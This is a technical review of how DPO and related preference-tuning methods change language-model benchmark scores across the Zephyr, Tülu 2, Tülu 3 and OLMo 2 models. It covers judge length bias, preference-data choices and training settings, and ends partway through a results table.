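In the one-pass comparison, adding DPO produced a large gain on MT-Bench but raised AlpacaEval by only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 on each score. Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain as large on both benchmarks. The released model's 5-point gain on AlpacaEval is clear. The team chose that model by comparing MT-Bench scores for different numbers of passes, which may slightly inflate its MT-Bench result.

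The third row of the table shows that the preferred responses alone don't produce the gain. When the model only imitated them, its AlpacaEval score fell by 7.1 points, nearly four standard errors, though the paper treats this as no effect. Ettinger and colleagues found the same thing two years later with the reasoning version of OLMo 3, where further SFT on the preferred responses lowered every score, while DPO on the same data raised scores. The model seems to learn from the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses.

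DPO without SFT did very badly, partly because the model never learned the chat template. In one example it correctly answered a question about overtaking a runner, then kept printing the markers that separate turns. Its score of 30.8 probably understates how well it could answer.

Tunstall and colleagues also claim that DPO improves academic performance. Zephyr scores 61.4 on MMLU and 62.0 on the ARC science questions, and leads the other 7B chat models in their table. But the table includes neither the Mistral base model nor Zephyr's own SFT model, so it can't show what DPO changed. The closest comparison is Mistral-Instruct, which has the same base model and scores 55.4 on MMLU, but the two models also differ in their SFT data.

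The Zephyr paper says that Zephyr is much worse than proprietary models at mathematics and coding. It shows one word problem that the SFT model got wrong and the DPO model got right, but labels the example as cherry-picked. When Ivison and colleagues ran Zephyr through the Tülu 2 tests, it scored 28.0 on GSM8K, compared with 34.0 for Tülu 2 7B before DPO and 59.0 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. Zephyr beat Llama 2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench's ten mathematics questions, where GPT-4 gave them average grades of 4.45 and 3.30 respectively. GSM8K is better evidence because it has more questions and a fixed answer to each. Neither result shows whether DPO helped or hurt, because nobody reported scores for Zephyr's SFT model on either benchmark's mathematics questions.

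Judged scores can also be unstable across reports. Zephyr's AlpacaEval win rate was 90.6 in its own report and 86.3 in the Tülu 2 report, where Ivison and colleagues fixed the version of GPT-4 used as the judge. Llama 2-Chat 70B's win rate rose from 92.7 to 94.5, so the gap between the two models grew from about 2 points to about 8. The judge's version is a likely cause. The change in Zephyr's score is almost as large as the gain from all three passes of DPO.

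### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

Ivison and colleagues applied Zephyr's DPO settings and preference data to Llama 2 models and tested each model after SFT and again after DPO. The table gives the changes.

| Measure | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | −0.03 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| MMLU | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
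| BBH | −3.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| HumanEval | +3.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| TyDiQA | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |
| Length of AlpacaEval responses | +15% | +37% | +40% |

AlpacaEval scores rose at every model size. MMLU scores didn't change, and the changes on GSM8K and HumanEval are small enough to be noise on tests with about 200 and 164 questions. The team concludes that DPO leaves most abilities largely unchanged, except multilingual ability. That is a fair conclusion, although BBH scores fell by 2 to 3 points at two of the three sizes.

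At 70B, the loss on TyDiQA outweighed the gain on AlpacaEval, and the average over seven tests (these six and ToxiGen) fell by 1.7 points. The same model had the highest MT-Bench score of any open model at the time. (At 7B, the paper prints an average gain of 1.6 points, but its own scores give 2.4.)

Ivison and colleagues suggest that DPO on mostly English data made output in other languages less familiar to the model. Longer answers are another possible cause, as they were for the losses during SFT, and the F1 formula shows how large the effect can be. If P is the share of the response's words that match the reference answer and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, then

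$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is two words long, a response with exactly those two words scores 1. A ten-word sentence that contains both is equally correct but scores 0.33, because its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1. The TyDiQA losses and the growth in response length both increase with model size, from 7B to 13B to 70B. Zephyr's AlpacaEval responses are nearly twice as long as those of Tülu 2 7B after DPO, and it scores 23.7 on TyDiQA, compared with 44.5 for the Tülu model. Three sizes and one outside model are too few to show that longer responses cause the losses, and AlpacaEval responses are only a rough guide to the length of a model's TyDiQA answers. Still, it would be premature to attribute all of a 17.8-point drop to lost language ability.

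Preference tuning may involve a trade-off that is visible in the MT-Bench category scores but not in the averages. At all three model sizes, writing and role-play improved while mathematics and coding got worse. At 13B, for example, writing rose from 7.30 to 8.70 and coding fell from 4.30 to 3.60. The evidence is weak because each category has only ten questions with follow-ups, and neither GSM8K nor HumanEval shows a consistent decline.

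### Llama 2-Chat compared with its base model

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with SFT and then RLHF, but didn't release the intermediate SFT model. Ivison and colleagues tested the base models and the finished chat models, so their tables show the combined effect of the two stages. Llama 2-Chat can also be compared with Tülu 2, which was trained from the same base models with SFT and DPO. Both columns for each size show changes from the base model.

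| Test | 7B: Llama 2-Chat | 7B: Tülu 2 with DPO | 13B: Llama 2-Chat | 13B: Tülu 2 with DPO | 70B: Llama 2-Chat | 70B: Tülu 2 with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +5.0 | +8.9 | +1.2 | +3.3 | −3.6 | +3.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | +22.5 | −16.0 | +24.5 | +3.5 | +16.0 |
| BBH | −13.7 | +6.2 | −8.6 | +0.5 | −17.0 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | −2.8 | +13.2 | +0.6 | +16.4 | −8.0 | +8.8 |
| TyDiQA | −28.5 | −6.7 | −24.4 | −16.8 | −18.2 | −26.8 |

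Llama 2-Chat's large losses on reasoning and multilingual questions at every size look like an alignment tax. But a high chat score doesn't require its losses on BBH, GSM8K and HumanEval, since Tülu 2 has almost the same AlpacaEval scores (85.1, 89.5 and 95.1, against 87.3, 91.4 and 94.5 for Llama 2-Chat). We can't tell from this comparison which of Meta's stages caused the losses. Tülu 2 also had an advantage on two of these three tests because its SFT data included worked reasoning and GSM8K training questions.

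Some of Llama 2-Chat's losses probably come from the scoring. On BBH, the program looks for the phrase "So the answer is" and reads the first word after it. If the phrase is missing, it compares the whole response with the stored answer. A chat model that explains its answer in other words will fail this check even when its reasoning is right. The 13B chat model's GSM8K score also looks suspicious. It is lower than the 7B model's (9.0 versus 12.0), yet GPT-4 graded the 13B model higher on the mathematics questions in MT-Bench (3.45 versus 2.40).

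### Length bias in judged chat scores

Tülu 2's responses grew longer as its AlpacaEval scores rose, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward longer responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias by changing only the prompt. It asked the same models to be as concise as possible, to answer normally, or to give as much detail as possible. The judge compared each response with a normal one from GPT-4 Turbo.

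| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Normal: raw | Normal: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Without correction, one sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself from 22.9% to 64.3%. When asked for detail, Claude 2.1 got a higher raw score than the normal June 2023 version of GPT-4.

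To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions. For an instruction x, let z_m be the tested model's response and z_b the reference model's. The predicted probability that the judge prefers z_m is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

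where σ is again the logistic function and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The first term captures how good the model is overall, and the last captures how it does on harder or easier instructions. The tanh function flattens out, so a response that is already much longer than the reference gains little from growing further. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both responses were equally long.

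When a model is exactly as good as the reference, the first and last terms are zero. If its responses are also always one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.6, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or 0.46, and the model wins 61% of comparisons. The correction sets the length term to zero, which lowers the win rate to 50%.

The length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were mainly open models that had gone through preference tuning. One DPO-trained version of Mistral, whose responses were 28% longer than the reference, dropped from 34.9 to 30.0 and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the bias toward longer responses.

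Length control doesn't remove all of the bias. Claude 2.1 still gains 5 points when asked for detail, though some of that gain may be deserved if the more detailed answers are better. The published version also doesn't correct for other biases, such as a judge's bias toward lists or toward its own outputs. The bias toward its own outputs matters here because GPT-4 or GPT-4o rated the training pairs for Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, and a version of GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval. Part of a rise in score may therefore come from training a model to match GPT-4's preferences, which sometimes differ from people's.

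### Tülu 3 at three sizes

Lambert and colleagues used the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, and the models still gained about 20 points. The table gives the scores before and after DPO.

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | Change | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | Change | 405B SFT | 405B DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | +21.1 | 26.3 | 49.6 | +23.3 | 30.4 | 49.8 | +19.4 |
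| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | +8.3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | +0.5 | 82.4 | 85.0 | +2.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | +10.5 | 53.7 | 62.3 | +8.6 | 63.4 | 59.9 | −3.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | +8.1 | 91.1 | 93.5 | +2.4 | 93.6 | 94.2 | +0.6 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | +2.8 | 78.9 | 83.3 | +4.4 | 84.4 | 86.6 | +2.2 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 46.3 | −2.3 | 55.7 | 55.4 | −0.3 |
| BBH | 69.7 | 68.7 | −1.0 | 82.6 | 84.8 | +2.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | +0.8 |
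| DROP | 61.3 | 62.5 | +1.2 | 77.2 | 74.1 | −3.1 | not run | not run | |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | −2.3 | 92.9 | 92.4 | −0.5 | 95.7 | 97.2 | +1.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 78.6 | −2.8 | 87.3 | 88.4 | +1.1 | 93.3 | 93.9 | +0.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | +9.3 | 55.7 | 67.9 | +12.2 | not run | not run | |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | −5.9 | 94.4 | 89.0 | −5.4 | 87.7 | 85.5 | −2.2 |

Length alone probably doesn't explain the AlpacaEval gains. Dubois and colleagues found that asking a model for more detail raised the corrected score by at most 5 points, a quarter of what DPO added here. Other changes in style could still explain the gains.

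The average score rose at every size, but AlpacaEval supplied much of the increase:

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Sum of all changes | +49.3 | +43.4 | +21.7 |
| Change in the average | +4.1 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| AlpacaEval's share of the sum | 43% | 54% | 89% |
| Change in the average without AlpacaEval | +2.6 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Median change | +2.0 | +1.7 | +0.7 |

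At 405B, the nine tests other than AlpacaEval rose by a total of 2.3 points, which is little reason to run DPO on the largest model for anyone who cares more about mathematics, code and knowledge than chat. The smaller models gained more, partly because their suites included TruthfulQA, which rose a great deal and was left out at 405B. But gains also shrank with size on the same nine tests, which all three models took, averaging 2.0 points at 8B, 1.2 at 70B and 0.3 at 405B.

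The larger models had less room to improve on some tests. On GSM8K, the 8B model started at 76.2 and the other two started above 91. On IFEval, all three models ended between 81 and 85, and the 8B model gained the most because it started almost 10 points lower.

MATH fell by 3.5 points at 405B, which a ceiling effect can't explain. The test has 5,000 questions, so the drop is too large to be noise from the choice of questions, but it comes from a single training run. RLVR later raised the score by more than it had fallen.

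On the knowledge benchmarks, the 70B model scored 4.4 points higher on MMLU after DPO but 2.3 points lower on PopQA. If DPO had given the model more knowledge, its PopQA score should have risen too. In this MMLU setup, the model reasons before answering, so the gain more likely came from better reasoning or cleaner answer formatting. The fall in DROP could be another effect of F1 scoring, though the 8B model's DROP score rose.

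### OLMo 2 as a test on another base

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adapts the Tülu 3 recipe to the OLMo 2 base models, so its results show whether these changes depend on Llama 3.1. The team generated new responses with openly licensed models and OLMo 2 itself, and GPT-4o again rated them. The table gives the change from SFT to DPO.

| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +7.1 | +17.7 | +26.8 | +27.2 |
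| IFEval | +16.6 | +6.1 | +11.6 | +11.4 |
| GSM8K | +6.9 | +8.0 | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| MATH | +0.9 | +5.0 | +5.7 | +10.9 |
| MMLU | +3.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| PopQA | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| BBH | +0.2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| DROP | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.3 | +7.4 | +6.8 | +12.2 |
| Safety | −3.3 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −1.9 |
| Average | +3.7 | +4.5 | +5.4 | +7.1 |

Scores for chat, instruction following and mathematics again improve, while those for factual recall and passage reading barely change and the safety average falls slightly. Excluding AlpacaEval, the average gain is 3.3 points at 1B, 3.0 at 7B and 13B, and 4.8 at 32B.

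Those figures look better than Tülu 3's partly because OLMo 2 includes no code tests, since its models weren't trained for coding. On the nine tests left after removing code and AlpacaEval, Tülu 3 gained 3.7 points at 8B and 2.2 at 70B. Without code tests, OLMo 2 can't show whether the small coding loss in Tülu 3 8B would happen again.

OLMo 2 also shows that larger models don't always gain less. Its 32B model had the largest average gain of the four. After SFT, it scored 78.4 on GSM8K and 35.9 on MATH, compared with 91.1 and 53.7 for Tülu 3 70B, so it had more room to improve. The SFT model's score seems to predict the effect of DPO on mathematics better than its size does. The 1B model is an exception. It started at only 13.2 on MATH and gained 0.9, perhaps because most of the problems were too hard for it.

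MMLU scores changed less consistently. They stayed flat at 7B and 13B while AlpacaEval scores rose by 17.7 and 26.8 points, which is further evidence that chat scores can improve greatly without better academic knowledge.

### Which changes recur

Eleven models have scores from before and after a DPO stage: three sizes of Tülu 2, the original OLMo 7B, three sizes of Tülu 3 and four of OLMo 2. The changes below exclude the safety and truthfulness tests.

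| Test | Models | Rose | Fell | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (either version) | 11 | 11 | 0 | +7.1 to +27.2 |
| IFEval | 7 | 7 | 0 | +0.5 to +16.6 |
| GSM8K | 11 | 9 | 2 | −4.5 to +8.1 |
| MATH | 7 | 6 | 1 | −3.5 to +10.9 |
| MMLU | 11 | 7 | 4 | −1.2 to +4.4 |
| DROP | 6 | 5 | 1 | −3.1 to +1.2 |
| BBH | 11 | 6 | 5 | −3.0 to +2.2 |
| HumanEval | 7 | 3 | 4 | −2.3 to +3.1 |
| PopQA | 7 | 1 | 5 | −2.3 to +1.0 |
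| TyDiQA | 4 | 0 | 4 | −17.8 to −1.9 |

Preference tuning raises scores most consistently on AlpacaEval and IFEval. It lowers TyDiQA scores just as consistently, though only the older recipes include that test. HumanEval and BBH scores rise for some models and fall for others, mostly by amounts that noise could explain. PopQA scores fall more often than they rise and stay the same for one model, but in five of the seven comparisons the change is less than half a point. All eleven models come from the Allen Institute and its collaborators, so they aren't independent replications.

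Mathematics scores changed differently under older and newer preference-tuning recipes. For the four models with the older recipe, Tülu 2 and the original OLMo, GSM8K changed by between −4.5 and +3.5 points, and the average change was slightly negative. All seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models improved, by 5.6 points on average. BBH shows a similar but much smaller shift, with scores falling for all four older models and one of the seven newer ones. All eleven models used some form of DPO, so DPO alone doesn't determine whether mathematics scores improve. The newer recipes differ in their preference data, their loss function and the SFT models they start from, and these totals can't separate the effects of the three.

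## How preference data and training settings change the result

Changing one part of preference tuning at a time can separate the effects of the data, the loss function and the starting model better than comparing complete training recipes.

### Which preference data helps which ability

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B and ran DPO on each of 14 public preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people picked the better response. StackExchange pairs forum answers by their votes, and PRM800K pairs a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one. In Nectar and UltraFeedback, models wrote and rated the responses.

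| Ability | Tests | After SFT | Lowest after DPO | Highest after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 55.4 | 54.7 (HH-RLHF) | 55.7 (StackExchange, Chatbot Arena 2024) |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, BBH | 47.8 | 46.0 (HH-RLHF) | 50.9 (UltraFeedback) |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | 45.1 | 37.7 (Chatbot Arena 2024) | 46.6 (PRM800K) |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 54.7 (PRM800K) | 69.3 (UltraFeedback) |
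| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | 91.8 | 58.1 (Chatbot Arena 2024) | 93.1 (HH-RLHF, Nectar) |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1 and 2, IFEval | 44.2 | 43.4 (PRM800K) | 52.8 (UltraFeedback) |

After DPO, knowledge scores stayed within a point of the SFT model's on all 14 preference datasets. Instruction following improved on 13 datasets and truthfulness on 12, while coding rose on seven and fell on seven. UltraFeedback gave the highest average across the six abilities, 61.0, up from 56.8 before DPO. Truthfulness and instruction following accounted for 85% of that gain. Ivison and colleagues conclude that public preference data mostly improves chat-related abilities and style and does little to teach new facts.

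More pairs didn't guarantee a better result. The two web datasets, with 500,000 pairs each, averaged 56.9 and 57.8, while HelpSteer averaged 58.0 with 9,270 pairs.

The team also built preference pairs from UltraFeedback in different ways. Pairs built only from the strongest, middling or weakest models' responses gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the strength of those models hardly mattered. Ranking the full set's responses by separate ratings for each aspect gave 61.0, and ranking them by a single overall rating gave 60.3. The team concludes that the choice of which response to prefer matters more than the quality of the responses. The evidence that response quality matters little is stronger than the evidence that the choice matters, because the two ranking methods differed by only 0.7 points, with a single run of each.

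UltraFeedback originally included 811 prompts from TruthfulQA. Training on only those prompts gave a truthfulness score of 55.7, slightly below the SFT model's. This is some evidence that leaked test questions were not the main source of UltraFeedback's truthfulness gains, although training on so few examples is a very short run.

### What mattered in the Tülu 3 preference data

Lambert and colleagues built the Tülu 3 pairs on UltraFeedback's plan, with GPT-4o rating each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They tested most of their choices at 8B:

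| Change to the data | Effect |
|---|---|
| More unique prompts | Several scores rose |
| More pairs from the same 64,000 prompts | 383,000 pairs did about as well as 64,000; DROP, GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly |
| New prompts instead of prompts from SFT | Slightly better; the best mixture used both |
| Some responses from the SFT model itself (on-policy data) | The average rose |
| New responses and ratings for the prompts of existing datasets | Better than the original pairs |
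| Persona pairs for instruction following | IFEval and the average rose |
| Persona pairs for mathematics or code | No gain on the targeted tests; the average fell slightly |

The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models rate the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of ratings. Average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public, reached 57.2, so using an open judge instead of a proprietary one probably lowers scores very little.

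The failure of the mathematics and code pairs is more surprising, since SFT data for a skill usually improved that skill. The instruction-following pairs may have succeeded because of how the team built them. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and a response to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response to the original. Each pair therefore contrasts obeying a constraint with breaking it, and IFEval measures whether responses obey constraints. Adding a different set of pairs, which constraint-checking programs had filtered from about 66,000 to 26,000, helped much less, raising IFEval by only 1 point.

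Lambert and colleagues list 14 mixtures, with average scores from 60.54 to 62.27. Mixtures ranked next to each other differ by 0.13 points on average, which is far too little to tell them apart with single runs. The 1.7-point gap between the best and worst mixtures is more likely to be real, but the team didn't measure how much scores vary when a DPO run is repeated.

Their best mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. They suggest the gap is wider at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's responses come from models weaker than the one in training. The number of prompts could also explain part of the gap, since the final mixtures contain 271,409 pairs at 8B and 334,302 at 70B, several times as many as UltraFeedback.

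### PPO, reward models and prompts

Data was one of four ingredients that Ivison and colleagues compared. They also trained with PPO, using the same pairs to train its reward model. PPO's average was 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than DPO's on each of five datasets, and 0.7 points higher overall. The largest difference was in coding, where PPO scored 2.9 points higher. DPO lowered the coding score below the SFT model's on three of the five datasets and PPO never did, so much of PPO's advantage in coding came from avoiding a loss. PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness.

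Better reward models helped less than their test scores suggested. RewardBench checks whether a reward model ranks known pairs correctly. The "best of 16" column gives the gain from sampling 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, with no further training.

| Reward model and its data | RewardBench | Best of 16: gain over SFT | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
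| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, six datasets | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, six datasets | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst average score after PPO. The paper emphasises the 5-point GSM8K gain from a larger reward model, but the GSM8K sample again appears to have only 200 questions, so a difference of that size is within sampling error.

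Changing the PPO prompts clearly improved scores only when the prompts closely matched the test. With a 70B reward model and GSM8K's own training questions, the GSM8K score rose from 46 to 62. Adding mathematics and code prompts to the general pool lowered the average score by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. On Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, mostly because the reasoning score fell by 20 points. The paper describes this drop only as a failure to improve.

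Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This order partly reflects which options they compared. They tested 14 preference datasets, some of them poor, but only two algorithms, both with settings chosen in pilot runs. The algorithm's second place is especially uncertain. When Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on Tülu 3 data, PPO scored slightly lower. However, they hadn't tuned the reward model for PPO, and each PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO.

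### Length normalisation and other settings

Standard DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens of a response. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A response of 400 tokens then contributes 4 to the sum and one of 100 tokens contributes 1, although the model has changed equally for both. Long responses therefore have more influence on training. Length-normalised DPO, the variant behind Tülu 3, replaces the sum with d(y), the average change per token in a response of |y| tokens:

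$$d(y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{|y|}, \qquad L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_c) - d(y_r)\,]\big)$$

Both responses in the example now contribute 0.01 before multiplication by β. This is why β is much larger here than in standard DPO. With β = 5, the formula multiplies the total for a 500-token response by 5/500, or 0.01.

Lambert and colleagues chose this loss after a series of runs on UltraFeedback, all from one early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7:

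| Method | Learning rate | β | Passes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| Standard DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0325 | 1 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
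| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only two of the eleven runs beat the starting model, and the main risk on this data was evidently training too aggressively. With three passes at the higher learning rate, a larger β, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, always gave a better score. Cutting training from three passes to one, with everything else unchanged, raised the average by 3.9 points.

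The runs are weaker evidence that length normalisation itself is better, because the length-normalised loss was tried six times and standard DPO only once, with three passes over the data. The table does not show what standard DPO would have scored after one pass.

At 70B, the best learning rate depended on the data:

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
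| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The earlier mixture scores 1.6 points higher than the final mixture at the higher rate, but 3.2 points lower at the lower rate. A team that compared them only at the higher rate would have kept the worse recipe. Each score comes from one run, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

The 1.7-point range across mixtures and the 10.5-point range across settings for length-normalised DPO do not show that settings matter more than data, because the two sets of runs use different data and, judging by their scores, different starting models. A range also depends on how bad its worst option is. The settings include β = 2, which lowered scores severely, while the listed mixtures are mostly variations on one that already worked. The best settings improved on the SFT checkpoint by only 1.6 points. In the 70B table, the only one that varies both factors, changing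 the data and changing the learning rate have effects of the same size.

The best stopping point also depends on the test. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO for three passes, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, but IFEval peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8K peaked at the end of that pass. Weakening the KL penalty also raised AlpacaEval 2 and lowered GSM8K. Part of the alignment tax in these runs therefore came from using settings that favour AlpacaEval 2.

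Newer model designs add further training settings. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sends each token to 6 of 64 specialised subnetworks, called experts. Earlier training used two mechanisms to spread tokens evenly among the experts. The team switched both off during DPO to limit changes in which experts handle which tokens.

### GSM8K losses under SimPO and similar methods

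SimPO did poorly in the Tülu 3 runs, though its own developers reported large gains on chat tests. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, keep the length normalisation, drop the reference model and require the preferred response to win by a margin γ:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

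The SimPO paper omits the reference model from its reward because a model generates text from its own probabilities alone. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its own loss, the preferred response still had the lower average log-probability. Length normalisation was essential to SimPO. Without it, a Mistral 7B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its responses became long and repetitive.

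SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 from all four starting models, by 3.8 to 6.4 points, but math performance declined. The table gives GSM8K scores for SimPO and five of the eight other methods in the comparison. The "Base" columns start from models the team trained with SFT on UltraChat, and the "Instruct" columns start from the assistants the companies released.

| Method | Includes an SFT term | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
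|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | no | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | no | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| KTO | no | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| CPO | yes | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | yes | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| RRHF | yes | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0 to 44.7 but lowered GSM8K by 18 points and MMLU by 1.4. The GSM8K drop is far larger than noise would produce on a test with 1,319 questions.

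Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO held up because its loss includes an SFT term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. Losses that depend only on the gap between two responses can make both less likely. This is especially harmful in mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single token. The full results mostly fit this explanation. GSM8K fell by more than 5 points in 14 of 20 cases for the five methods without an SFT term, but in only 1 of 16 for the four methods with one. The exception was RRHF on Mistral 7B Base, which fell to 4.8, so an SFT term does not always prevent a large drop.

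Meng and colleagues also mention the training data, the settings and a possible mismatch of chat templates during testing as possible causes. UltraFeedback, which supplied their prompts, can't be the whole cause. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the reasoning average of Tülu 2 13B by 3.1 points in experiments by Ivison and colleagues, but lowered that of a Llama 3 8B model with the same SFT data by 2.4. Tülu 3 8B gained 8.1 points on GSM8K during its DPO stage. Preference tuning thus commonly lowers mathematics scores, but the loss is avoidable.

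### Learning from the contrast between responses

Training Zephyr and OLMo 3 Think to imitate the preferred responses lowered their scores, while DPO on the same preference pairs raised performance. The DPO stage of the released OLMo 3 Think models did not improve every score, however. At 32B, Ettinger and colleagues report that the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from 75.8 to 81.9, but the IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

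Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference tuning can improve a model even when both responses in a pair are worse than the model's own, because the model learns from how the preferred response differs from the rejected one. SFT trains the model to imitate the example responses, so it helps only if they are better than what the model already writes.

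The first test used an easily counted trait, the number of bold headings per response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO on pairs with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings. DPO made the model use far more headings than any example in the data, until nearly every word became a heading. The results with reversed and equal pairs show that the contrast between the responses in each pair caused this, since DPO without that contrast had almost no effect.

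They then replaced Tülu 3's preference data. For the same prompts, a small model wrote every preferred response and an even smaller one wrote every rejected response, with no judge. The table compares the small models that wrote the preferred responses with Tülu 3 8B before and after DPO.

| Model | MMLU | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 59.7 | 41.6 | 66.2 | 7.2 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
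| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.9 | 39.6 | 75.7 | 18.7 | 76.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 69.5 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 17.8 | 64.0 | 57.5 |
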